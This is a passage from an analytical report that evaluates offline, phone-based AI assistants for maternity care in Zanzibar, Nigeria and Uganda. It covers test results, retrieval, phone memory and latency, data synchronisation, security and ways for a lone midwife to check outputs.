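| Gemma 3n | Plain | 30% | 1.9% | 24.4% | 4 |
| Gemma 3n | New | 35% | 0.6% | 31.4% | 11 |
| Gemma 3n | New, with consultation steps | 39% | 0% | 28.8% | 15 |
| Qwen3.5 | Plain | 30% | 0.3% | 8.3% | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 | New | 42% | 0% | 12.5% | 0 |
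| Qwen3.5 | New, with consultation steps | 55% | 0% | 4.2% | 0 |

A score of 28% is probably better than it sounds. Even the large model conveyed only 42% of the key facts with the same prompt, which limits answers to under 200 words, so the lists are hard to cover in full. A comparison with what a nurse would write unaided would be more useful, but Ren does not report one.

The paper pays too little attention to its harm column. About one in six answers from the version used in the app was potentially harmful, which Ren defines as a small risk that someone would often catch. In a clinic with one nurse, that person would have to be the nurse.

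### Two models of the same size

Gemma 3n was more helpful than Gemma 4, conveying more key facts with every prompt. But it also gave 30 dangerous answers across the three prompts, compared with one from Gemma 4. Dangerous answers are those that would harm a patient if a nurse followed them as written.

One of the cases was a two-week-old baby with jaundice, dehydration and an infected umbilical cord. Gemma 3n recommended treating the infection with ceftriaxone and ampicillin. In a jaundiced newborn, ceftriaxone can release bilirubin, the yellow pigment behind jaundice, and the bilirubin may then damage the brain. The safe choice is ampicillin with gentamicin. In another case, Gemma 3n gave about a tenth of the correct penicillin dose for syphilis.

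Ren used a second language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to recheck every answer the scorer had marked as dangerous. Claude classified about 21 of Gemma 3n's 30 flagged answers as serious errors. Gemma 4's only flagged answer turned out to be standard first aid for a choking child.

Finding no genuinely dangerous answers in 312 cases is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. The second model checked only the answers the first had flagged, so any dangerous answer the first model missed was not counted.

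Each prompt that made Gemma 4 more helpful also raised its share of potentially harmful answers. But Gemma 4 with the consultation steps conveyed more key facts than Gemma 3n did with the plain prompt, and fewer of its answers were potentially harmful. A newer model with a better prompt can therefore improve on an older one in both respects. The table thus supports a weaker claim than Ren's conclusion that a model this small cannot be both helpful and safe.

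Gemma 4's answers also stayed closer to the sources. Ren gave the models suitable guideline passages for 2,989 questions and used two other language models to check the answers for claims that contradicted the passages or went beyond them. With the new prompt, the two checking models found such claims in 3.3% of Gemma 4's answers, 6.5% of Gemma 3n's and 3.7% of the large model's.

The real rates are probably higher, because the first checker misses some errors. Ren's correction for this puts Gemma 4 at 23%, but that figure also includes sound advice that doesn't appear in the three passages. The gap between the two small models is more believable than either model's exact rate.

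Larger models were safer and more helpful. Ren tested models without retrieval, ranging from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Harmful answers fell from 26% at 2 billion to 16% at 4 billion, the size used in the app, and to between 6% and 9% at around 30 billion. The share of key facts in the answers rose from 27% to about 47% over the same range, and still larger models did no better. Storing the small model's parameters at low precision caused almost no loss of quality, so a phone's main limitation is the size of the model that fits in its memory.

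### Why looking up guidelines did not help

In Ren's tests, retrieval, which is meant to supply what a small model doesn't know, made the average answer slightly worse. With the new prompt, Gemma 4 conveyed 33% of the key facts without retrieved passages and 28% with them, and about 16% of answers were harmful either way. Switching to a better search model improved the passages but not the answers.

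*mamabench and mamaretrieval* (Ren, 2026) describes a retrieval test with 3,185 questions. The test grades each passage from 0 to 6, so that a passage that answers the question scores higher than one that is merely on the same topic. The app's search model came third of seven, in a field that included cloud systems, and 78% of the passages it fetched were at least partly useful. Ren calls retrieval on the device "essentially solved" because of this ranking.

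On the Kenyan cases, however, only 40% were relevant, and the average grade was 2.1 out of 6, although the library held something relevant for 96.5% of these cases. So the problem looks far from solved for the questions most like those a nurse would ask.

Ren suggests that the small model makes poor use of good passages. Three passages may also contain only part of a long protocol, and guidelines don't cover every question. The tests cannot separate these causes. Retrieval may also do better on maternity questions alone, because some of the Kenyan cases fall outside the maternity library's main subject.

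Even a good search can return contradictory advice. Ren found 16 questions for which two passages in the library contradicted each other. For example, one WHO document defines active labour as starting when the cervix has opened to 4 cm, and another defines it as starting at 5 cm. A midwife who asks when to begin plotting the labour chart could get either answer.

Ren kept retrieval in the app anyway, because a citation gives the nurse a page to check and the library can hold local protocols that the model wasn't trained on. These are reasonable grounds, but the usual argument for retrieval is that it makes answers more accurate.

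### What clinicians thought of the Nigerian assistant

Clinicians did some of the scoring in the Nigerian study, published in November 2026. HelpMum, the organisation behind the assistant, first compared Google's Gemma 4 E2B with the smaller Qwen3.5 0.8B, both small enough for an ordinary phone.

Okenla and colleagues tested Gemma and Qwen in 45 conversations totalling 312 turns. A language model scored each on keeping track of facts from earlier in the conversation, such as the stage of pregnancy. Gemma scored 3.9 out of 4 and Qwen 2.2. Qwen was faster and needed less memory, but HelpMum chose Gemma because an assistant that loses track of how far along a woman is may give her the wrong advice.

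HelpMum's doctors wrote 150 questions, 20 of them about emergencies, and a marking key for each. Three clinicians rated Gemma's answers from 0 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety, relevance and clarity. An answer passed if its average score was at least 3.2 and no reviewer flagged a critical error. Of the 150 answers, 147 passed.

The three reviewers did not agree closely enough for this figure to mean much. Two of them gave an average of 3.97 and the third gave 2.63. Their agreement on safety was 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement. The pass rule also favoured lenient marking. If two reviewers gave full marks, the answer failed only if the third averaged below 1.6 or flagged a critical error. The third reviewer flagged a critical error in one answer, which failed although the other two had seen none.

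Okenla and colleagues also tested retrieval, using a simpler search than MAM-AI's that looks for shared words instead of comparing embeddings. The library holds 21,673 clinically checked questions and answers that HelpMum drew from conversations with its earlier chatbots. The search found an acceptable passage for 74 of the 150 questions, and Gemma answered each of those 74 once with the passage and once without.

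A language model compared the pairs:

- 11 answers were better with retrieval.
- 52 were about the same.
- 4 were worse because of what the search had returned.
- 7 were worse in some respect, but the researchers could not tell whether the passage was to blame.

The average scores for usefulness, safety, correctness and actionability barely changed.

In the four answers that retrieval made worse, the assistant used irrelevant material from the retrieved passage. The first question was about a woman with a headache and disturbed vision, both possible signs of pre-eclampsia, who needed immediate referral. The search returned advice on weight gain, and the assistant added body mass index and weight trends to the handover note. In the second, a woman with rapid weight gain, swelling and a headache got the right advice to contact a clinic urgently, along with irrelevant advice about itching. The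 third question was about which health records to keep, and the assistant answered about diet. The fourth was about why babies need vaccines, and the reply digressed into breastfeeding and medicines.

None of these four answers looks likely to injure anyone. One of the seven unclear cases is more worrying. A pregnant woman had itching at night, which can be a sign of a liver disorder. The search found a passage with the correct advice, which was to contact a health worker promptly, but the model weakened this to mentioning the itching at her next visit.

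Both studies used Gemma 4 models, but with different libraries and kinds of search, and neither found that retrieval improved the average answer. The HelpMum test supplied passages automatically, whereas the finished app searches only when the model triggers a search. That might avoid some of the irrelevant material, but Okenla and colleagues have not tested this.

### Five days in Luweero

EaseHealth is further along than MAM-AI or the HelpMum assistant because health workers have used it in their clinics. Its developer, Crane AI Labs, built it on MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter medical version of Gemma, and trained the model further on Uganda's national clinical guidelines. EaseHealth covers maternity care, child health, malaria, pneumonia and tuberculosis.

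Google's *Offline MedGemma deployment for health workers in rural uganda* describes a five-day test in Luweero District. At 15 health facilities, 268 workers agreed to take part, and they recorded at least 87 assessments without a connection, or about one for every three workers. Use may have been limited partly because most health workers' own phones had too little memory to run the app.

During the test, a midwife opened EaseHealth in the middle of a complicated four-hour delivery. The app flagged eclampsia as a risk. She ran the appropriate checks, ruled eclampsia out and made her own decision about the woman's care. The woman delivered safely.

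This account comes from Google and the developer, which both have an interest in the product, although Google says the developer's clinical partners verified the case. A single case cannot show that the app is accurate or beneficial. According to Google, the flag was a false alarm, and the mother might have delivered just as safely without it. Google does not report how many of the other assessments were correct or whether the app missed anyone who was ill. The midwife reportedly checked the flag before acting on it, as the designers hoped, but checking it took some of her attention during a difficult birth.

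Google also reports that the developer reduced the model's invented statements by 62%, but doesn't give the original rate. Crane AI Labs has published more detailed scores for a related model that is more cautious than its main one. The scores were generated by another language model, Google's Gemini.

The cautious version scored 4.4 out of 5 on diagnosis questions but about 3 on conditions the developer held back from its training. It met 5 of the developer's 12 targets for release. Its worst score, 1.1, was for "special populations", a category that includes pregnant women. The developer blames the guidelines, which give little detail on such patients for many conditions. The version in Luweero may have done better, but a buyer for a maternity clinic should ask for its score in this category first.

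### Saying little or risking an error

Developers can make a small assistant more cautious or more forthcoming through their choice of model, training and prompt. Tests like Ren's tend to favour caution. With the plain prompt, a third of Gemma 4's replies only referred the nurse to a doctor, yet the scorer marked none of them as dangerous. The scores do not capture the harm such a reply could do. If a woman is bleeding heavily and the nearest doctor is hours away, she could die because the nurse has lost time and learned nothing.

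Ren's choice of the more cautious model still has a good argument behind it. A nurse can see that an answer is vague and look elsewhere, but she may not be able to tell that an answer is wrong. A nurse who already knows that ceftriaxone is unsafe for a jaundiced newborn will ignore advice to give it, but the tool is meant to help nurses who don't know this and so have no reason to doubt the advice.

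One wrong digit in a drug dose can do serious harm, and developers handle this risk differently. MAM-AI's instructions allow the model to name standard drugs and typical doses, with a reminder to confirm them against the local protocol. EaseHealth leaves doses out. Crane AI Labs found that a model with 4 billion parameters confused drug names, so the lab removed treatment and dosing from the training material and taught the model to refer such questions to the national guidelines. This cautious version scored full marks for refusing those questions.

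Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, put the refusal in ordinary code instead. Aletheia is a general diagnostic assistant for Uganda that works offline, though on a laptop and not a phone. Before the language model runs, a filter checks the clinician's text for a request and a hazard, such as a drug dose. It refuses only if it finds both, so a note that a patient has already had 500 mg of ceftriaxone doesn't trigger a refusal. Because the filter runs every time, the refusal doesn't depend on an instruction in the prompt, which a small model may ignore. The filter made no mistakes on 21 test questions.

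The evidence on Aletheia's diagnoses is thin. It put the right condition first in 8 of 10 test cases, but those cases came from the same templates as most of its training data. Two of the researchers also plan to sell Aletheia.

Leaving out doses prevents only some errors. It would have prevented the error in the syphilis answer, where the drug was right but the amount was wrong, but not the one in the ceftriaxone answer, where the drug itself was dangerous and the question did not ask for a dose. Preventing that second error means refusing all treatment questions, as Crane AI Labs' model does. Nurses then need a printed guideline or a fixed guideline app within reach, for example to find the dose of magnesium sulphate when a woman has a seizure at night.

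## What do phones, power and rare connections allow?

Language models are by far the most demanding of these tools. miniPIERS needs only a few lines of arithmetic, and the ultrasound networks from Google and UNC ran on refurbished phones that cost less than $250. A language-model assistant needs several gigabytes of working memory, which many cheap phones don't have.

Working memory (RAM) holds what the phone is currently using, while storage holds its installed apps and files. MAM-AI takes up about 4.3 GB of storage, including 3.7 GB for the language model and less than 0.3 GB for the guideline library. A nurse can free up storage by deleting photos and videos, but she cannot add RAM to her phone.

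### Fitting four billion numbers into a phone

A model with four billion parameters is essentially a list of four billion numbers. Developers usually train it with 16 bits for each number, and a byte is 8 bits:

4 billion × 16 bits ÷ 8 = 8 billion bytes, or 8 GB

Quantization stores each number with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model takes up a quarter of the space:

4 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 2 billion bytes, or 2 GB

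Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software must round. It divides the numbers into small blocks and keeps a scale for each block. If the scale is 0.1, it stores 0.34 as 3 and later reads it back as 0.3. These rounding errors had almost no effect on answer quality in Ren's tests. Developers can reduce the effect further by simulating the rounding during training, so the model learns to compensate. Google publishes versions of Gemma 4 trained this way.

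The running app needs more than 2 GB of memory, partly because the model keeps intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes. University of Virginia Research Computing's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* lists 2.4 GB for a 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, plus 0.4 GB for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the conversation alone would need 11.6 GB, so phone apps have to keep prompts short.

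A model's name can also understate its size. MAM-AI uses Gemma 4 E4B, where "E4B" stands for four billion "effective" numbers. That count leaves out large tables that the model uses only for quick lookups. Google says the model needs 4.5 GB of memory with 4-bit numbers, which implies about 7.5 billion numbers in all. A special phone format stores some layers with only 2 bits per number, which reduces the memory needed to 2.5 GB.

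Ren calculates that MAM-AI needs a phone with at least 6 GB of memory, because the model uses about 3.3 GB while running and Android and the rest of the app use another 1.5 to 2 GB. The smaller Gemma 4 E2B uses about 1.7 GB, which lowers the minimum to 4 GB. To leave room for other apps, Ren recommends 8 GB for the larger model and 6 GB for the smaller one.

The 4 GB minimum looks too optimistic. When Okenla and colleagues tried to start E2B on a simulated 4 GB phone, the system shut the app down once it was using about 2.7 GB of memory. They used the text-only phone format, for which Google lists just 0.84 GB. The smaller Qwen model loaded but had not finished its first full answer after ten minutes. MAM-AI is a different app and might do better, but until someone runs it on a real 4 GB phone, clinics should treat 6 GB as the minimum even for the smaller model.

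### How long the nurse waits

| Assistant and model | Device | Chip used | Typical time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAM-AI, Gemma 4 E4B | Flagship tablet, 16 GB | Main processor | 43 seconds |
| MAM-AI, Gemma 4 E4B | Flagship tablet, 16 GB | Graphics chip | 19 seconds |
| MAM-AI, Gemma 4 E2B | Flagship tablet, 16 GB | Main processor | 21 seconds |
| HelpMum, Gemma 4 E2B | Samsung phone, 6 GB | Main processor | 14.3 seconds |
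| EaseHealth, MedGemma 4B | Samsung A16 phone, 8 GB | Not stated | 40 seconds, with the app already warmed up |

The apps can't be compared fairly on these times. HelpMum's figure comes from nine requests, none of which used retrieval, and the slowest took 25.5 seconds. Its answers were also short, at about 111 tokens. The user waited 8.6 seconds for the first word, so processing the question took longer than generating the reply.

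Retrieved passages make the reading stage longer, especially on the main processor. Using that processor, Ren's tablet took about 13 seconds to produce the first word of an answer with no passages and 55 seconds with fifteen. The graphics chip took only 3.5 seconds with fifteen. MAM-AI uses the main processor by default because that option works on more devices, and it retrieves only three passages because answers with more than about five took over a minute.

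Nurses will probably wait longer for an answer than the 43 seconds Ren measured. Ren timed the app before rewriting the prompt that had produced many short "see a doctor" replies, and the fuller answers take longer to generate. Ren also estimates that the cheaper phones clinics are likely to use would be about half as fast, which would double the 43 seconds to nearly a minute and a half. That wait is tolerable when a nurse is planning an antenatal visit, but a protocol on the wall is quicker when a woman is bleeding heavily.

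### A fault that appears on only some chips

Ren also found an error that depends on the hardware. The test tablet's graphics chip calculates with 16-bit numbers by default because this is faster, while the main processor uses 32-bit numbers. This setting is separate from quantization, which affects how the device stores the model.

When the text passed about 5,000 tokens, rounding errors on the graphics chip made the model more likely to produce an asterisk. Each asterisk made another more likely, and the answer turned into a string of them. The same prompt failed the same way every time on the graphics chip but produced a normal answer on the main processor.

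Switching the graphics chip to 32-bit numbers fixed the fault but made answers to long prompts 21% to 34% slower. Ren instead limited the text to 4,096 tokens, safely below the length at which the fault occurred.

A nurse would recognise a string of asterisks as a fault, but a rounding error that changed one digit of a dose would be much harder to notice. A developer who tested only on the main processor would find neither fault. Ren warns that answers may differ between phones even when the stored model is identical. The software that MAM-AI relies on can reportedly fail without an error message on Mali graphics chips, which are common in phones without a Qualcomm chip. The app should then switch to the main processor, but Ren has not tested this.

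Developers cannot test an app on every phone that health workers own. In *Use of a health worker-targeted smartphone app to support quality malaria RDT*, a study in Busia County, Kenya, health workers used 86 Android models from 18 brands. A ministry that issues a single model avoids much of this problem, because the developer can test the app on the hardware that nurses will use.

### The phones health workers have

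*Informal mhealth at scale in Africa* surveyed community health workers in three countries and found that almost all used their own phones for work, even those with an official phone. Smartphone ownership was about 90% in Ghana, 70% in Malawi and 40% in Ethiopia.

*Bridging the gap between community health workers’ digital health acceptance and actual* found that 58% of community health workers in Uganda had access to a smartphone, and two-thirds of those phones came through the health ministry or its partners. Midwives may be more likely to have one. *Acceptability of a Whatsapp Triage, Referral, and Transfer System for Obstetric Patients* reports that 13 of 18 midwives in a rural part of Liberia owned a smartphone, compared with a third of community health assistants.

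These figures count all smartphones, many of which could not run a language model. Google calls the lack of memory in health workers' phones a primary barrier to expanding EaseHealth in Uganda. The developer is now looking for ways to run it on 4 GB phones.

Waiting for cheap phones to improve may not work either, because memory has become expensive. The research firm Omdia estimates that memory makes up more than 64% of the component cost of phones under $99, and it expects shipments of phones under $400 to fall by more than 22% in 2026 (ITWeb, *Sub-$400 smartphone shipments to take a knock*, 2026). Davison (2026) reports in *Memory crisis weighs on Africa’s smartphone market* that first-quarter shipments in Africa were already down 12% from a year earlier.

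Manufacturers of cheap phones therefore have good reason to include less memory. Developers can respond with smaller models, but in Ren's tests the 2-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers more often than the 4-billion-parameter one. A ministry may have to choose between issuing a few phones that can run a better assistant and putting a worse one on the phones that staff already carry.

### Battery, heat and charging

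Neither Ren nor Okenla and colleagues measured how much battery their assistants use over a shift. A rough calculation suggests that occasional questions would use little of it. If a phone has a 19 watt-hour battery and draws 8 watts while it produces an answer, both plausible figures for a modern phone, a 43-second answer would use about 0.1 watt-hours, or half a percent of the battery. Thirty questions would use about 15%. An ageing battery, a bright screen and a constant search for a weak signal could easily affect battery life more than the model does.

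Heat could be a bigger problem. Phones slow down when they get too hot, and Ren gave the tablet ten seconds to cool between runs. A nurse asking several questions in a row on a hot ward may get slower answers than in the tests.

For charging a phone, having power when it is needed matters more than total energy. A 10-watt solar panel produces 40 watt-hours in four hours of full sun, enough on paper to fill the phone's battery twice, but a week of rain could still leave the clinic with a dead phone. Staff who also use the phone as a torch or to call the hospital have good reason to save the battery for those uses.

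The tests of these assistants were too short to show how many phones would need replacing in a year. A health ministry planning a budget would have to use the replacement rate from other programmes that issue phones, and allow for the higher price of a phone with enough memory.

### Updates without a signal

Staff can install MAM-AI, an offline assistant, on a phone by downloading it over Wi-Fi or copying it from a USB drive or memory card. The model alone would take about eight hours to download on a steady connection of one megabit per second, so having a district officer bring it on a memory card may well be faster.

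The guideline library would take only 37 minutes at the same speed, which is a point in favour of retrieval when guidelines change. Okenla and colleagues keep HelpMum's library separate from users' conversations, so staff can replace one without touching the other. EaseHealth's model learned Uganda's guidelines in training, so after a change the developer may have to retrain it and get several gigabytes onto every phone.

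However, the model keeps what it learned in training even when its library is replaced. MAM-AI's instructions tell the model to answer from established medical knowledge when the retrieved passages don't fit the question. It could then give the old advice even though the new guideline is on the phone.

Clinics will also install updates at different times. Suppose a ministry changes the definition of active labour from 4 cm of dilation to 5 cm, and one health post installs the new library in March while another waits until September. For six months, midwives at the two posts may start the labour chart at different points. A hospital that receives women from both could misjudge how long a labour has lasted.

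Printed guidelines also go out of date, but they usually have a date on the cover. An app can show the date of its library beside every answer and warn users when the library is old. Supervisors who bring updates can record which phones have them. Locking the app after an expiry date would be a mistake, because the clinics hardest to reach would lose it first.

Phones also have to send information back to the server. HelpMum's app stores conversations and technical records while the phone is offline, then sends them when it reconnects. In the test by Okenla and colleagues, the server confirmed receiving the data in 46 of 47 attempts. The Kenyan malaria app worked similarly. *Use of a health worker-targeted smartphone app to support quality malaria RDT* reports that 31% of the app's photos reached the server within an hour. The rest arrived once there was a connection, and the study team lost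 no data.

Such delays are acceptable for monthly reports but not for an emergency referral. A midwife who enters a referral on an offline phone still has to warn the hospital another way, because the woman may arrive before her record does.

Synchronisation is harder when two people edit the same patient's record offline. One midwife might enter a blood pressure of 160 in the morning and another might enter 130 that evening. If the server keeps only the latest version, the dangerous reading disappears. Keeping both readings with their times avoids this.

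### Lost and shared phones

A tool that keeps a patient's details off a server may still store them on a phone, which can be lost, stolen or lent. An offline-first app may also upload them later, as HelpMum's does with conversations, so a buyer should ask what data leaves the phone and when.

Encryption scrambles the stored data so that only someone with the key can read it. On a phone, the key usually depends on the screen lock, so encryption offers little protection if the phone has no PIN or a thief takes it while it is unlocked. It does not protect the data from anyone who knows the PIN. In the Ugandan survey, *Bridging the gap between community health workers’ digital health acceptance and actual*, about 13% of the community health workers with access to a smartphone shared it with acquaintances.

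An app that stores patient records on a shared phone needs its own PIN and should lock itself after a few minutes. Entering the PIN can be difficult in the delivery room, where a midwife wearing gloves may have no free hand. The app could let her open the guidelines and ask general questions without a PIN, and require one only for patients' records.

Many organisations rely on erasing lost phones remotely, but the command cannot reach a phone that stays offline. The app can limit how many records are exposed by deleting them from the phone once the server confirms it has received them. In a clinic that rarely has a connection, a lost phone may hold weeks of records that have not been uploaded. Those records could be exposed, and the clinic also loses them unless someone has copied them to paper or another device.

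## How can outputs be checked without a connection?

An offline tool can give wrong answers for months before anyone outside the clinic finds out, because the answers stay on the phone. People can check it before staff start using it, in the room with the patient, or later from the records. In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, Elnaeem (2026) advises sonographers who use AI to check it at all three stages. A midwife working alone has fewer colleagues to ask than a hospital sonographer, so she needs checks that one person can do with a blood pressure cuff and a printed guideline.

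### What a clean test proves

Ren found no genuinely dangerous answers when MAM-AI, the Zanzibar assistant, answered 312 written cases. That limits how often the app can be dangerous, but not very tightly. If each answer has a probability p of being dangerous, the chance of 312 clean answers in a row is (1 − p)^312. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

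(1 − p)^312 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / 312 ≈ 0.96%

This shortcut, known as the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of cases in a test with no failures to give an approximate upper bound on the failure rate. The clean result is therefore compatible with up to about 96 dangerous answers in 10,000 questions, though the true number could be zero. A clinic whose staff ask 30 questions a day would reach 10,000 in eleven months. Testers would need about 3,000 answers, none of them dangerous, to bring the bound below one in 1,000.

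The bound holds only if the cases resemble the questions that nurses will ask and the scorer recognises every dangerous answer. If the scorer caught only two in three dangerous answers, the bound would rise to 1.4%. The count of zero dangerous answers excludes one that the scorer marked as dangerous but a second model cleared. Ren says a clinician still needs to confirm such rulings. If that answer was dangerous, the bound is about 1.5%.

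The same arithmetic limits what a health ministry can learn from a test in its own clinics. Suppose it tests whether an ultrasound model recognises babies that are not head-down. If 4% of babies near the due date are not head-down, 500 scans will include about 20 of them. A model that identifies all 20 could still miss up to 15% of such babies in wider use. A test of this size can expose a gross failure, such as a model that rejects half the sweeps from the local probe, but it cannot show that the model is safe.

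Clinicians also need to read a sample of a language model's answers. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's scores with experts' scores for an online chatbot in India. The scores were similar, but the experts' comments showed systematic differences that were not visible in the scores.

More than one clinician should check a tool's outputs, because clinicians disagree. Noora Health, a non-profit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical messages a month from Indian families, asked two of its clinicians to label 769 messages as emergencies or not. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two agreed on 83%, although they saw the same information, and that the senior clinician's label settled the rest. The three reviewers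 of HelpMum's Nigerian assistant agreed far less about safety. A tool's test report should state how often its reviewers agreed before they settled their differences.

### Changing the detail that matters

A model can do well on typical cases but miss the detail that makes a case atypical. *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this built at HelpMum. (Ren's similarly named question set is a different test.) Three clinicians wrote 217 pairs of maternity and child health cases. In the second case of each pair, they changed as few details as they could to make a different diagnosis correct. They might change a symptom, its severity or its timing, or add a risk factor or another illness.

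In the first version of an invented case, a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant has painless bleeding, which suggests that the placenta is covering the cervix. In the second version, the bleeding comes with constant, severe pain, which suggests that the placenta is coming away from the womb.

The table shows six of the eight set-ups. "Targeted retrieval" is the researchers' own method. Ordinary retrieval tends to fetch nearly the same passages for both cases because the cases are worded similarly. The targeted method lists the patient's details, checks whether the passages cover each one, and searches again for any that are missing. It also gives the model instructions based on its earlier mistakes.

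| System | First case right | Second case wrong, when first was right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 50.4% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary retrieval | 77.4% | 39.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o, targeted retrieval | 77.0% | 35.9% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 25.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 25.8% | 60.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, targeted retrieval | 81.6% | 20.3% | 65.0% |

The best system got the first case right in 177 pairs but got the second wrong in 36 of them, about one in five. Adewuyi and colleagues interpret such failures as fixation, meaning the model keeps its first diagnosis when the evidence has changed.

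The reported numbers don't support that reading, at least for GPT-4o. With targeted retrieval, it got the second case wrong in 60 of the 167 pairs where it got the first right, and in 18 of the 50 pairs where it got the first wrong. Both rates are 36%, so success on the first case made no difference. The second cases may just be harder. The test still shows that a model can diagnose 77% of the first cases correctly but get both cases right in only about half the pairs.

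None of these models is small enough for a phone. Newer large models would probably do better, but a phone assistant may well do worse. *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with 31 billion parameters, about eight times as many as MAM-AI's, and it got both cases right in 63.6% of pairs. In 94 of the 434 cases, the model at first ran on without giving a usable answer and was prompted again to finish. If those cases count as failures, the score drops to 45.2%. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the model scored 53.5%. A test of a phone app should count unfinished answers as failures, because the nurse would be left without an answer. *MamaReason* also notes that some pairs differ in several details, so a failure does not always show which detail the model missed.

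A district team could write its own pairs of test questions. Some pairs could change one detail, such as a woman's blood pressure from 130 to 165 or the start of labour from 39 weeks to 33, to check whether the advice changes as it should. Other pairs should ask the same thing in different words, since MAM-AI gave a much vaguer answer about "hyperemesis gravidarum" than about "severe nausea". At 43 seconds an answer, 20 pairs would take about half an hour on a device like the tablet Ren used.

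### What a lone midwife can test

At the bedside, the value of a check depends mostly on the kind of output.

| Output | What the midwife can do | Where the check falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-eclampsia flag | Repeat the blood pressure, test the urine, ask about symptoms | The condition can worsen after a reassuring check |
| Baby not head-down | Feel the abdomen | It takes practice, and some babies are hard to feel |
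| Fetal heart rate | Count the beats for a minute with a fetal stethoscope | She may be hearing the mother's pulse, so she should feel that too |
| Gestational age | Compare it with an early scan or the last period | Late in pregnancy she may have neither |
| Treatment or dose | Look it up in the guideline | The clinic's copy may be missing or out of date |
| Chance of a complication within 48 hours | Recheck the measurements and keep watching | Only time can show whether the estimate was right |

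The best checks use information the tool did not have. If an app reads a blood pressure monitor from a photo, looking at the display again will catch a misread digit but not a faulty cuff. A second reading with another cuff can catch both. Repeating the measurements behind a miniPIERS score checks the inputs but not the formula, which is one reason to ask about symptoms the score leaves out. Whether a normal second reading justifies keeping the woman at the clinic is a separate decision.

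Gestational age is the hardest of these outputs to check. Elnaeem advises sonographers to treat every automatic measurement as provisional and confirm that the software has placed its markers on the right parts of the body. A blind-sweep model gives a number of days but places no markers, so the midwife has to compare the number with something else.

If the woman had a scan early in pregnancy, the midwife can easily compare the model's estimate of gestational age with the scan's. If she first comes for care in her ninth month and does not remember her last period, the midwife may have only the height of the womb to go on. That height depends on the baby's size, and so, to some extent, does the model's estimate. A small baby can therefore make both estimates too low, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

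The midwife can use the same checks when the tool raises no flag, but nothing prompts her to. The simplest safeguard is to measure blood pressure and ask about danger signs at every visit, whatever the tool shows.

### Citations and picture quality

A citation helps most when it leads to a short, specific passage. For example, one passage in MAM-AI's library lists when to withhold or delay magnesium sulphate, a drug used against seizures: fewer than 16 breaths a minute, no knee reflex, or less than 30 ml of urine an hour over the past four hours. A midwife can take a couple of minutes to compare this passage with the app's answer and the woman's condition.

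Citations make some errors easier to spot than others. In Ren's test with suitable passages, the checking models flagged 44 of 2,989 answers for contradicting the passages and 55 for adding unsupported claims. A nurse who opened the cited page could spot a contradiction. If the answer had added a claim, she would not find it on the page, but she could not tell whether it was false or came from another source. She could notice an omission only by reading the whole passage. Checking the citation also would not help if the search had retrieved the wrong page, as when one answer cited a student exercise.

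Image-quality checks have a similar limit, because an image can be clear enough to answer one question but not another. Elnaeem describes a trial in which eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned the hearts of 240 adults, guided by software with a quality meter. Experts could judge the size of the main pumping chamber in 98.8% of the scans, but the size of the large vein that returns blood from the lower body in only 57.5%. A blind sweep can also produce sharp images that lead to a wrong result from the model if the operator moved the probe backwards.

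A quality check helps an operator decide when to repeat a scan. It should name the task it was designed for, such as estimating gestational age, so that a midwife does not take a green light as reassurance about the placenta or the baby's health.

### Fixed rules on top of a model

Developers can also add danger-sign rules that apply whatever the model produces. Noora Health's first system gave a language model a list of danger signs and asked it whether each message was an emergency. In the new system, the model only translates the message into standard symptoms, such as "vaginal bleeding", and works out details such as the stage of pregnancy. Ordinary code then applies rules that clinicians wrote, 231 of them at the start.

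In a test of 427 messages, 147 of them emergencies, the old system caught 83 emergencies and the new one, which runs written rules as separate code, caught 119. False alarms rose from about 44 to 73. Jagga and colleagues also tried putting the rules in the model's prompt instead, and that version caught 123 emergencies, so the gain came from writing the rules down. Running them as code made the mistakes easier to trace and correct.

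One missed message gave a pregnant woman's blood pressure as 167. The model correctly classified this as severe high blood pressure, but the rule applied only to women in the high-risk pregnancy programme, and she was in the general one. The remedy was to extend the rule to every pregnancy. In another case, a woman had passed her due date, which was not on the list of symptoms. A rule can also be too broad. One classed any prolonged bleeding after birth as an emergency.

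The chatbot that Jha and colleagues tested has a safety layer that runs before the model writes a reply. The layer uses fixed rules and a search for messages similar in meaning to known danger signs, and it answers urgent messages with a reply that experts wrote in advance. In a test of 150 questions, it caught 86.7% of emergencies. When the layer misses an emergency, the model can still advise urgent care at a later step.

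Both Indian systems need a connection and have to interpret free text. An offline tool can avoid much of the difficulty of interpreting text by giving the midwife a form. If she enters a blood pressure of 167, a few lines of code can flag it. A rule that flags any systolic pressure of 160 or more would also catch the woman at 38 weeks whom miniPIERS scores under 5% despite a pressure of 180. Such rules are safest if they can add flags but never cancel one. They cannot help if nobody takes the blood pressure or if no rule covers the emergency.

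### Why a confidence score may not help

The software would be more useful if it could warn the nurse when it was likely to be wrong. MAM-AI already calculates how similar each passage is to the question, so Ren tested whether a low score could serve as a warning that the search had failed.

The score separated relevant from irrelevant passages with an AUC of 0.72, meaning that a relevant passage outscored an irrelevant one 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, Ren found no cut-off that worked well. About a fifth of the passages fully answered the question. A cut-off of 0.50 kept 90% of these, but about three-quarters of the passages it kept did not fully answer the question. A cut-off of 0.60 discarded three-quarters of the passages that did, and most of the passages it kept were still inadequate.

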